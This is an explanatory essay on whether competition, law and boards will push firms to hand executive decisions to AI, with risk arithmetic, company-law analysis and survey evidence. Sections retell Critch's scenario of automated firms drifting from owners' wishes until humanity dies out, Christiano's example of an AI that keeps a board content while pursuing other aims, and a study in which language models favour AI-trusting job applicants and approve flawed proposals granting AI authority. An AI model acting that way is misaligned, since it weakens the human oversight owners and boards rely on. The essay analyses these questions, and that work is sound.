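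But a giant firm also has more to lose. Suppose that by delegating to AI, the $500 billion firm gains $80 million a year from better ordinary decisions, but slightly raises its chance of a disaster, such as a ruinous acquisition, that would halve its value. The disaster would cost $250 billion, so the gain disappears if the yearly risk rises by more than about one in 3,100. The threshold is the same for a smaller firm, because the gain and the loss both shrink in proportion to its size.

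No board could measure a change in risk that small. If 1% of such firms normally suffered a disaster each year, a trial would need more than a million years of company records from firms with AI, and as many from firms without it, to detect the increase reliably. The bankruptcies in simulated companies show that the danger is real for current AI agents, but they don't show how large it would be at an established firm with human checks.

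The result depends heavily on how much better the AI is. If it raised the firm's value by 1% a year, the same percentage by which share prices rose for a recession CEO, the gain would be $5 billion. Shareholders could then accept an extra 2% chance of the disaster each year. AI might also reduce the risk, since human executives make ruinous acquisitions too. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $250 million, three times the gain from better ordinary decisions.

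A firm can delegate decisions to AI gradually. It can start by letting AI set the price of one product, where a mistake costs little and the firm can soon tell from the results whether the system is any good. Acquisitions are riskier to delegate because a firm makes few of them, one bad one can do lasting damage, and the board may not know for years whether the advice was sound.

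## Would competition force firms to hand decisions to AI?

According to the third premise, a board that distrusts AI could not leave important decisions to its executives for long, because firms that delegated them to AI would do better and the rest would have to follow or lose their customers. The claim comes mainly from essays about where advanced AI might lead. Nobody has tested it directly, but economists have studied a closely related question for years: how badly managed firms survive among better ones.

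### The production web and the corporate pyramid

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines several technology companies selling "management assistant" software that analyses a company's cash flows, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff, and companies in nearly every industry use it to replace managers, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that don't use it fall behind and come under pressure to adopt it. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, and humanity dies out.

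Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up with their customers. His main point is that the story ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, one firm that refused to delegate would not stop delegation from spreading while competitive pressure remained.

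In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, Drago describes how competitive pressure would work inside a large firm. He assumes that AI keeps improving until software can do most office work. The first capable agents do entry-level work for at most half the cost of a person, and firms respond by hiring fewer graduates, which is easier than dismissing anyone. Better agents then make junior managers unnecessary, and a recession or a bad quarter gives firms an occasion for layoffs. Shareholders demand the savings, and competitors are already making them. Eventually only the senior executives remain, and some boards conclude that AI agents, which can keep track of everything the company does, would run it better than the chief executive.

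Drago calls this last step his most speculative, because legal barriers could prevent it for a very long time, perhaps forever. He also expects sceptical investors, unions and weak competition to slow the earlier steps. The fall in junior hiring resembles the start of his account, though AI's role in it is uncertain. The evidence that generative AI has removed layers of managers is even weaker.

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a forerunner of both accounts. It describes an imagined battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with algorithms because each change is profitable. Alexander then imagines that algorithms also own the company and that it sells only to other automated companies. He has doubts about this part, since people finance the first companies and buy what they make, and he thinks people could drop out of the economy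 only by accident. But a firm could replace its chief executive with software while people remained its owners and customers.

The essays combine three routes by which delegation to AI could spread. Firms that delegate could take market share from those that don't. Rivals could copy them, perhaps before losing any customers. And shareholders or lenders could demand delegation, even at a firm with no close competitor.

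### Advice, approval and unsupervised decisions

How much control an executive loses depends on what the firm lets AI do. If AI only gives advice, she still makes the decision herself. If AI proposes a decision for her approval, she can reject it. If AI decides unsupervised, she finds out only after it has acted, if at all.

At the top of firms, AI mostly gives advice. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, summarised in Poland Insight's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping How Top Executives Make Decisions*, more than half of top executives used AI to support their decisions. One in six used it at every stage of developing strategy.

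AI more commonly makes decisions unsupervised at lower levels of a firm. In a 2026 survey by IBM, chief executives estimated that AI made 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected 48% by 2030. Typical examples are updating prices, allocating stock, rerouting shipments and fixing technical faults (Business Today, 2026). But IBM (2026), which sells AI, describes such decisions at the leading companies as "backed by human judgement", so people may still approve some of them.

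One firm can use all three levels. The startup Skyfall AI makes Steve, a system that runs small online businesses. For each kind of decision, the owner chooses whether Steve acts alone, acts and notifies the owner, needs approval, or is blocked from acting. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval above that. Raising the limit to $300 would shift many decisions from the owner to Steve without changing anybody's job.

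Speed gives firms a reason to raise such limits. Suppose a retailer's pricing manager needs eight minutes to check a proposed price change properly, so she can check 60 in an eight-hour day. She can keep up with an AI system that proposes 50 changes a day, but if it proposes 1,000, she can check only 6% of them properly. The system then effectively sets nearly all the prices even if she approves every one, so the firm may as well drop the approval step. Checking them all would take 17 managers, and the firm's prices would still change later than those of a rival that had stopped checking.

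Leaders already face a milder version of this problem. They have to review growing volumes of AI-generated work, according to a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders described in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026). Of those leaders, 37% said that responsibility for leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear.

Chief executives make fewer and slower decisions than pricing managers. Fair Play Talks reports a survey in which AI influenced more than 40 business-critical decisions a year for each chief executive, or roughly one every six working days, which leaves time to examine each one. A chief executive is more likely to lose real authority because she cannot follow the analysis, or because software has already made many small decisions that leave her few options, than because she decides too slowly. She could still come under time pressure if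 other companies automated their negotiations, as in Critch's story. A supplier's AI agent might offer a contract that expired in an hour, when her board needed a month to consider it.

### How long it takes to win a market

The time it takes delegating firms to win a market depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose they start with 1% of sales and grow faster than the other firms by g a year. Their odds against the rest (their sales divided by everyone else's) start at 1 to 99 and multiply by e^(gt) over t years:

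share / (1 − share) = (1/99) × e^(gt)

They have half the market when this equals 1, which takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6 divided by g.

| Growth advantage (g) | Years from 1% to half the market | Years from 10% to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 |

If g were 0.05, or roughly five percentage points of growth a year, the delegating firms would still have only 1.6% of the market after a decade, and few executives would notice them. If g were 0.5, they would have 60%, and a firm that had waited to delegate would be in serious trouble.

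Nobody has measured g for delegation to AI, but Bloom and Van Reenen (2010), in *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?*, give an estimate for good management in general. MBA students telephoned plant managers at thousands of manufacturers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracks performance and whom it promotes. The students didn't tell the managers about the scoring and knew nothing about the firms' results. Sales grew 4.4 percentage points a year faster at firms whose average score was one point higher. With that advantage, well-managed firms would need more than a century to go from 1% of a market to half.

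One point is a large difference, about 1.5 standard deviations across firms. The 4.4% figure is only a correlation, and growth may also make good management easier to afford. The survey leaves out pricing and takeovers because the right choice there depends too much on the circumstances. A chief executive would be handing over those decisions too, so AI's advantage could be larger or smaller than 4.4%.

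The calculation also assumes that customers move gradually. In a business with thin margins, firms could fail much sooner. If delegation cut costs by 5% and the delegating firms lowered their prices by as much, rivals with a 3% profit margin would have to choose between losing money and losing customers. But a growth advantage of 0.5 is hard to sustain for nine years, because a firm growing that fast needs new premises, equipment and staff, however good its decisions are.

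### Copying, and pressure from shareholders

Firms can usually copy a practice much faster than its early adopters can win customers. Suppose that delegating firms again start with 1% of the market but grow no faster than anyone else. If each year firms with a tenth of the sales not yet held by delegating firms began to delegate, delegating firms would hold half the market after about six and a half years. So unless delegation brings a very large advantage, it will spread mainly by imitation, and executives will delegate more often because they fear losing customers than because they have already lost them.

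Research on management supports the same conclusion. In *Management as a Technology?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015) compared over 10,000 firms in 30 countries. They attributed about a fifth of the differences in management between countries to how strongly markets shift sales toward better-managed firms. That leaves most of the differences to other causes, such as how far firms improve their own practices.

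Firms can also copy each other before anyone knows whether a change works. In IBM's surveys, 76% of organisations had a chief AI officer in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. The two surveys may have covered different companies, but the increase was too quick for most of these firms to have waited for evidence that the post raised profits. Appointing another executive is much easier than giving up decisions, but if delegation spread in the same way, its popularity would be weak evidence that it worked.

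Shareholders could push even a monopoly to hand decisions to AI. If they believed that this would raise profits, they could press the board to replace an executive who held back. A few large shareholders could do this more easily than many small ones. Bloom and Van Reenen found that firms owned by private equity funds, which buy whole companies to change and then sell them, were well managed compared with family firms and government-owned ones. Such a fund would not have to persuade thousands of small shareholders before it let AI set a company's budgets.

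AI could also weaken shareholders. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who gets advice from her board and can now get some of it privately from AI. To get useful advice from directors, she has to tell them what is going on in the company, which also helps them judge her. With AI, she needs them less, so she tells them less. Firms respond by choosing less independent boards, because a chief executive shares more with directors who are less likely to act against her. Such boards monitor her less and dismiss her less often.

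In this model, AI that only advises makes a chief executive more secure. The result may not hold for AI that could replace her, since directors could then compare the two. But firms are likely to use AI as an adviser first. By the time AI could do the whole job, her board might be unwilling to appoint it.

Lenders have less say in how a firm is run, but they make competition harder to ignore. Suppose two firms each earn $1 million a year before interest. One pays its bank $800,000 a year in interest, and the other has no debt. If rivals with better systems force prices down until each firm earns $600,000, the first can no longer pay its interest, and the bank can demand changes in return for more time. The second firm can carry on for years.

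### How firms could hold out

Many firms already survive with methods that are clearly worse than their competitors'. In American manufacturing, plants at the 90th percentile of their industry produced four times as much per employee as plants at the 10th, according to research cited by Bloom and Van Reenen. Differences in equipment and other inputs explained only half the gap. Large productivity differences appear even among makers of simple products such as boxes and block ice, and they mostly persist over time.

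Bloom and Van Reenen give several reasons. Where competition is weak, inefficient firms can stay in business. Family firms often have little debt and bought their buildings and machines long ago, so they can cover their running costs while earning a poor return on the family's money. Many are also badly managed, especially when the eldest son inherits the top job. Firms run by their founders also scored badly on management, perhaps because starting a company takes different skills from running a mature one. These owners could keep decisions away from AI for a long time if they were willing to accept lower returns.

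Managers may not know that their firms are behind. When Bloom and Van Reenen asked managers to rate their own firms from 1 to 10, with 5 as average, the mean rating was 7.1. The ratings did not correlate with the firms' management scores or results. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, a random group received free consulting. It cost about $250,000 per firm to provide and raised a typical firm's profit by $325,000 in the first year, according to PEDL (2017), a policy series on business in developing countries. The changes would have paid for themselves within ten months. The firms most often said they had not made the changes earlier because they had not known about them.

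Firms can struggle to copy a rival even when they know what it does better. American carmakers spent two decades trying to reproduce Japanese lean production, a system for cutting waste that depends on workers noticing and solving problems. Firms could have similar trouble delegating decisions to AI. A company can rent the same model as its competitor within minutes, but the model may be of little use until the company has organised its records, connected its systems and chosen which decisions to hand over. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), Lichtenberg attributes slow adoption partly to caution and partly to bad recruitment.

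These examples don't prove that firms could resist AI for as long. Ignorance is unlikely to hold them back, because every chief executive has heard of AI. New companies could also build their operations around AI from the start and avoid the reorganisation that made lean production so hard to copy. Surveys of existing companies would miss pressure from firms that do not exist yet. Bloom and Van Reenen found that tougher competition reduces the number of badly managed firms, because some close and the survivors improve. The effect may take longer than the essays suggest.

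Using the same AI as competitors can also limit the gain. If every airline sets fares with the same model, none has better judgement than the others, though an airline without it may still be worse off. The airlines would also make the same mistakes. Normally a firm that misjudges demand loses customers to a firm that doesn't. If the airlines all misjudge it together, none loses customers to the others, though an airline that had kept its own analysts could gain. In the survey reported by Fair Play Talks, 76% of chief executives thought they depended too much on too few AI vendors. Pricing software can also go wrong when firms don't share a model. Alexander mentions two bidding algorithms that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million because each was responding to the other.

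Some customers may prefer a firm run by people. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, argues that the public will probably accept executives who use AI to make better decisions, but that the reputational damage from replacing them entirely could outweigh the gains. Drago also expects industries that depend on prestige and personal relationships to resist longer. A family choosing a private bank, for instance, may want to know the person responsible for its money.

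Customers' preference for human leaders gives a bank a reason to keep its chief executive, but much less reason to let her make the decisions. Customers can see that she signs the letters and attends the meetings, but not whether she chose the lending policy or approved a proposal she had no time to read. The preference could therefore protect leaders' jobs and salaries while AI took over their decisions.

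### Would an automated firm still serve its shareholders?

In the second part of Critch's story, the companies stop serving anyone. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, objected to this part in the comments on Critch's post. He could not see why the companies would end up maximising production for its own sake if each company's AI were aligned, meaning that it tried to do what the company's owners wanted. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, trade at high speed and invest as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. If it foresaw a disaster, its AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board.

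Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it still understands what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, and competitors that have dropped them are gaining ground. So the board asks for fewer meetings, even though the AI warns that its decisions will fit the directors' wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they can't agree to do it, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. Each company drifts further from what its owners wanted, even though no board makes an obvious mistake.

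Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. To him, an AI that keeps the board content from day to day while moving away from what the directors really want is a standard example of misalignment. He thought researchers should fix the AI, whereas Critch wanted more of them to work on how companies and countries could reach agreements. Christiano also thought that looking after people would be only a tiny competitive disadvantage. He estimated that an investor who saved 95% of income while everyone else saved 99% would lose only about half of her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

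Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much the meetings hold a company back. Suppose a company that keeps its meetings starts with half the market. By the market-share formula, if they slow its growth by one percentage point a year, it still has 47.5% after ten years, and the board can easily keep holding them. If they slow it by 20 points, it has 12%, and the board will be under great pressure to stop. The size of the slowdown probably depends on the business. A few days' delay hardly matters to a company that builds power stations, but it could ruin one that trades with automated suppliers every minute.

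A different comment questioned whether serving shareholders is the right test. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by overcharging her as a customer. If she also owns shares in its main competitor, she may lose more on those shares than she gains on the company's. An AI chief executive that faithfully maximised the share price could therefore make many of the company's own shareholders worse off.

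Christiano disagrees with Critch about whether the owners would still benefit, but he accepts that an aligned firm would be fully automated. Executives would therefore lose their work and their decision-making role in both scenarios.

### What pressure at the top would look like

One sign that competition was taking decisions away from executives would be that firms which let AI make major decisions were gaining customers from similar firms that only took its advice. Rapid adoption of AI would be weaker evidence, and not enough by itself. If rivals were copying the firms that delegated, their executives would give up decisions soon after a competitor's executives had. They would do so sooner in industries where customers can switch easily than in protected ones, which would help to distinguish competition from fashion. Evidence of pressure from shareholders or lenders would include dismissals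 of executives who refused to delegate, or loan conditions that required delegation.

A company could test whether an executive's approval had become a formality by occasionally giving her a deliberately bad proposal to see if she rejected it. If she rejected nine in ten of these when she received five proposals a day, but two in ten when she received fifty, the number of proposals would be the likely reason she missed more.

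As of December 2026, no published data show competition forcing firms to hand top-level decisions to AI. In the survey reported by Fair Play Talks, 51% of chief executives still required human approval for business-critical decisions, and 34% would not let AI make any decision without oversight. IBM's figure of 25% concerns operational decisions, and the expected rise to 48% is a forecast by people whose companies have already invested in AI. Lichtenberg's complaint that many firms are moving slowly also suggests that competition is not yet hurting them for it.

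Chief executives feel pressure to succeed with AI. In a survey of 900 of them cited by Fortune (2026), 80% of those in the United States thought their jobs would be at risk if their AI projects failed, and 81% expected another chief executive to lose their job over an AI failure or crisis. This fear gives executives a reason to spend money on AI, but also a reason to keep it away from decisions that could end in scandal.

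A few people want to go much further by choice. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the investor Roelof Botha wrote that they wanted "a company built as an intelligence", according to Fortune (2026). They mainly want to remove the middle managers who pass information up and down, and doing so would not in itself take decisions away from the chief executive.

Skyfall comes closest to Drago's final step, on a very small scale. It bought three online businesses and put Steve in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business and fallen about 3% since purchase at another, and that the third is too new to judge. Skyfall describes the second more favourably, as stable after five years of decline. These are the company's own figures, and Steve had run the first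 two businesses for little more than two months.

No competitor forced Skyfall to hand decisions to AI, and a human owner still approves the most important ones. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups. The results so far are hard to interpret, even for the business that doubled its revenue, because new owners often change prices and marketing whether or not they use AI.

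## Law, boards and self-interest as limits on delegation

Skyfall could put Steve in charge of three businesses because it owned them. In a large company, several people share that power. The chief executive decides how to do her own job, the board can dismiss her, and the shareholders can replace the board. A founder with enough votes can overrule everyone else. The fourth premise is that the people in authority cannot or will not stop delegation, which depends on what each of them wants and what the law allows.

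### Who could replace a chief executive

A chief executive has little reason to abolish her own post, but she can easily let AI make its decisions. She needs nobody's permission to ask an AI system which factory to close, or to recommend its answer to the board as her own. If much of her pay is in shares, better decisions also make her richer. In a 2026 survey by Dataiku, which sells AI software, more than half of chief executives expected success with AI to become one of boards' main criteria for choosing a chief executive (*What Would CEOs Let AI Decide Tomorrow?*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). That gives her a reason to show that she uses AI well, but not that it could do the job without her.

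The board has the clearest legal power to replace the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and it usually chooses the officers, including the chief executive. Directors would keep their own seats if software replaced her, and any shares they own might rise. But a chief executive with influence over her board can use it to stay, and Bebchuk and colleagues think such influence is common. Directors also have a selfish reason to prefer a person, because they can blame and dismiss a chief executive who fails, but would have to explain why they chose software that failed.

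A founder can be much harder to remove. The Delaware Code lets a company issue classes of shares with different voting rights. If each of the founder's shares has k votes and every other share has one, she has a majority of votes once she owns more than 1/(k + 1) of the shares. With ten votes a share, that is about 9.1%. The company's charter can also give one director extra votes, so on a board of five, a founder with five votes would always outvote the other four directors if they had one vote each.

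Controlling the company with such a small stake changes the founder's incentives. Suppose her refusal to let AI run the company lowers its value by $1 billion. If she owns 9.1% of it, she loses $91 million and the other shareholders lose $909 million. Some founders would give up $91 million to stay in charge. Her votes would also let her put AI in charge even if every other shareholder objected.

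Ordinary shareholders have no job to protect, and they gain if AI makes the company more valuable. They can't appoint an AI system themselves, but they can elect directors who would. In Delaware, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove the whole board without giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, which shareholders can usually remove early only for misconduct or a similar cause. If such a board has nine members and three come up for election each year, shareholders need two annual meetings to replace a majority. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* lets a simple majority remove a director whatever his contract says, though he may speak at the meeting first and keeps any right to compensation.

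### What the law requires of directors

Neither Delaware nor Britain lets an AI system serve as a company director. Delaware requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that the same limit exists across the United States. A Delaware company's charter can transfer the board's powers, but only to another "person or persons".

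British law is looser. A company needs at least one human director, but according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the others may be companies or other legal persons. Software is neither a human being nor a legal person, so it can't be a director itself. Parliament has passed a stricter rule that would require every director to be human, with exceptions set by ministers. By August 2026 the government had brought that rule into force only for limited purposes, and the law firm Burness Paull advises that companies may still have corporate directors. For now, a company that takes all its decisions from software could therefore sit on a British board beside one human director.

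Delaware's section on officers does not similarly require them to be human. Its wording implies that people hold the posts, since it mentions resignation and says that one "person" may hold several offices. But it also says that a failure to elect officers does not affect the company. A private Delaware company could therefore probably leave the chief executive's post empty, have one person sign its documents and let software run the business under the board's direction. A listed company would have more difficulty, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires its chief executive and chief financial officer, or whoever does their work, to certify its financial reports personally.

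These rules settle who must vote and sign, but they don't stop a director from voting for whatever an AI system recommends. Directors' duties are more of a limit on that. In Delaware, directors are fully protected when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes that expert as a "person". A director who relies on an analyst's report is therefore better protected than one who relies directly on a chatbot, even if the analyst copied the report from the same chatbot.

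Directors also have a duty of oversight. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that they must try in good faith to have a reporting system that keeps them informed about the company, including whether it is obeying the law. But the court made directors liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. A board that never asked about its AI system after installing it might fail this standard, but one that tested the system, read the results and acted on warnings would probably meet it, even if no director examined most of the system's decisions.

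British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement, as well as reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who always approved an AI system's proposals because she could not follow them would have trouble showing that the judgement was hers. Directors' general duties can also apply to a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. Software is not a person, but this rule might apply to a founder who left the board and kept control of a system whose instructions the directors usually followed.

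In practice, it is hard to prove that directors did not use their own judgment, because the minutes of a meeting look much the same whether they weighed a proposal for an hour or had already decided to accept it. Shareholders also rarely sue over decisions that turn out well, so a board could lose real authority for years without a court examining how it voted.

### Decisions that software can compute

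Company law encourages owners to leave decisions to managers. Fagan explains why with the example of a manager who buys raw materials. If the owners order her to buy at a fixed price, she can't save money when the market falls. If they order her to buy at the lowest price, she may have to use a supplier that sells poor materials or is in trouble with regulators. Giving her discretion lets the company respond to facts that nobody listed in advance.

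If software can calculate the best decision, that discretion is worth less. Fagan's example is a newsletter that collects articles from the internet, sends them to subscribers, takes payment and adjusts its content to what people read, which leaves its owner almost nothing to decide. A larger company could put each activity like this in its own legal entity, governed by detailed instructions in a charter or contract. Each entity's manager would be more like a trustee who looks after property than an executive who makes business judgements.

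Oversight could shrink in the same way. Fagan imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At first, directors might need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software was better than the specialists, directors might only need to confirm that it still was, much as nobody checks a pocket calculator's answers by hand. He argues that directors should be able to rely on software as they rely on human subordinates, if they have good reason to trust it. But legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, whom he cites, argues that a board must keep some discretion to overrule AI to fulfil its duties.

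Fagan accepts that no corporation today eliminates managers' discretion, because nobody can foresee every change. His newsletter is also far simpler than a car company. His argument applies better to prices than to acquisitions, which are rare. Newer AI, such as a language model, can react to a rumour about a supplier without a rule for rumours, so owners may no longer need a manager for every unforeseen event. But they lose the main advantage of a written rule, which is that they can read it beforehand and know what it will do.

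The law might even permit a business with no human manager. Fagan thinks the law probably prohibits most versions, but he considers the limited liability company, a flexible form common among small American firms, the most likely route. Someone would set up the company, sign an agreement that binds it to follow the software, and then withdraw as its only member. Under a model law for American states, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but this rule is not mandatory. An owner who wanted to keep the profits could presumably sign the agreement and remain a member.

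### Does a firm need someone to blame?

People often argue that a company will always need a human head because somebody has to answer for its mistakes. Whether a figurehead would be enough depends on what people want her to do: pay compensation, take punishment, or be the company's public face.

A human chief executive adds almost nothing to the money available to compensate victims. Suppose an AI system illegally overcharges customers by $2 billion. A chief executive with $10 million of her own could repay only 0.5% of the loss, so the money has to come from the company or its insurers, whether a person or an AI set the prices. Delaware companies can also exempt their directors in advance from paying damages to the company for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

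A court can deter a person, but not software, by threatening to imprison her or ban her from running companies. The threat gives her a reason to check what she signs. If she has the time and knowledge to do that, she is not a nominal head. Otherwise, the threat mainly raises the salary she will ask for, and a big company could easily afford to pay her to take the blame. A 1% yearly chance of a penalty that she would pay $20 million to avoid would add about $200,000 a year, less than 1% of the $23.6 million that the largest American companies typically pay their chief executives.

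Directors' and officers' insurance covers legal claims against the people who run a company. An insurer cares how often claims arise and whether they arise together. If 100 clients each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If they all use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 100 in one year. It would have reason to charge more for that risk or exclude it, even if a person signed off on the model's decisions. But if AI proved to make fewer costly mistakes than executives, insurers might charge extra when people overruled it.

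A nominal head would be most useful for protecting a company's reputation, because she could meet employees, testify to lawmakers and resign after a scandal. This works only while people believe she was in charge. If an investigation showed that she had approved every proposal from the software without reading it, her resignation would not reassure people, and a successor's resignation over the same software would be even less convincing.

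The need for someone to blame is a better reason to keep a person in the post than to let her make the decisions, and the same is true of customers' preference for human leaders.

### How much executives use AI themselves

The best evidence on executives' own use of AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on surveys, conducted with central banks, of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. For the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone to confirm their identities and do not pay them to take part. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

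In a typical week, 28% of the executives did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was about 1.5 hours, or 3% of a 50-hour week. Chief executives used it more than finance chiefs did. Use was also rising quickly. In Britain, the share who never used AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

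Hours are an imperfect measure of influence, since an executive could spend five minutes asking AI one question and risk the company on the answer. The survey also covers many small firms, so it is a poor guide to giant companies, and its figures are about a year old. Still, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

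Surveys by companies that sell AI services suggest more reliance on AI. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,000 chief executives were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI's input. This doesn't mean they would let AI decide, and IBM itself advises against leaving regulatory filings or sensitive legal judgements to AI agents. Capgemini (2026) found that most of the 500 senior executives it surveyed used AI for research, analysis and summaries. They expected it to challenge their strategic thinking within three years, but not to make decisions alone any time soon.

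The most dramatic figures come from a poll of 200 business leaders by the research firm 3Gem. Futurism reports that 62% used AI to make "most decisions" and 46% relied on its advice more than on their colleagues'. These figures are hard to reconcile with average use of 1.5 hours a week unless "using AI" includes asking a quick question before a decision the leader has mostly made. But 140 of the 200 had second-guessed their own ideas when AI's advice conflicted with them. If that is common, executives could gradually lose control of decisions through their conversations with AI, without any change in policy.

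Few leaders expect to lose their own jobs to AI. In a survey reported by IT Brief UK, one in ten thought AI would likely replace them within a decade, and another 24% thought it possible. The share who did not believe it would happen fell from 65% in 2024 to 56%.

The heads of AI companies have been bolder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 interview that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work might be one of the easier things for AI to do one day. Neither was announcing a plan to step down. Both men know the job and the technology well, but their companies sell AI, and predicting that it could run a company helps to promote it.

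### Would AI choose people who trust AI?

Companies already use AI to screen job applicants. If the AI favoured applicants who trust AI, a company could gradually fill up with managers who were unlikely to resist delegation. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested for this bias with 566 real résumés. They had a language model rewrite each introduction in four ways. One version expressed strong trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed checking its work, one mentioned using AI without taking a side, and one did not mention AI. Seven models then chose between pairs of versions of the same résumé, so the qualifications were identical.

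All seven models preferred the résumé that expressed trust in AI to the sceptical one. The trusting version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 42 to 81 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, where the trusting version won about 90% of its comparisons if there were no ties. The bias was mainly against sceptics. The models also preferred résumés that did not mention AI to sceptical ones, but they did not consistently prefer open trust to neutral use of AI, and Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred neutral use.

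Mao and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate company boards. They told all members of each board to take the same attitude to AI and had the boards vote on 154 proposals. Some proposals were sound, and others had a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or sums that did not add up.

| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Extra approval when a flawed proposal gave AI executive authority |
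|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | +27.8 points |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | +36.4 points |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | +8.1 points |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | −3.5 points |

The sceptical board rejected most of the bad proposals and approved as many good ones as the trusting board did. Neither board favoured proposals labelled as AI-written. When Mao and colleagues changed only the label on a proposal from human to AI, the trusting board voted the same way and the sceptical board became stricter.

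The résumé results are more convincing than the board results. The board results are partly circular, because the model was told to trust AI and then approved AI's proposals, and real boards contain people who disagree with each other. GPT-4o is also an old model. Even the hiring bias may matter less in practice, because differences in qualifications outweighed it when the models compared different applicants. Nobody tested for the bias with candidates for chief executive, whom boards know far better than a résumé screener knows an applicant.

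Correcting the bias was difficult. When Mao and colleagues made GPT-4o score skills, impact and professionalism separately and ignore attitudes to AI, the trusting version's advantage over the sceptical one fell from 81 points to 54. But the penalty for sceptics compared with applicants who did not mention AI rose from 13 points to 63. A company that wants managers who will question AI should probably not let AI choose them without supervision.

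### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should ever delegate to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, more people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. They compare this to self-driving cars: if the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, people should drive less.

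Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he said AI might lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. But Mills noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

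Anthropic's rivals had already taken the opposite side in public, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Critics of the view Mills described fear that each sensible-looking transfer of authority makes the next one easier, until people can no longer take any authority back.

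Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused the article of confusing AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. He also thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses, for example to limit job losses.

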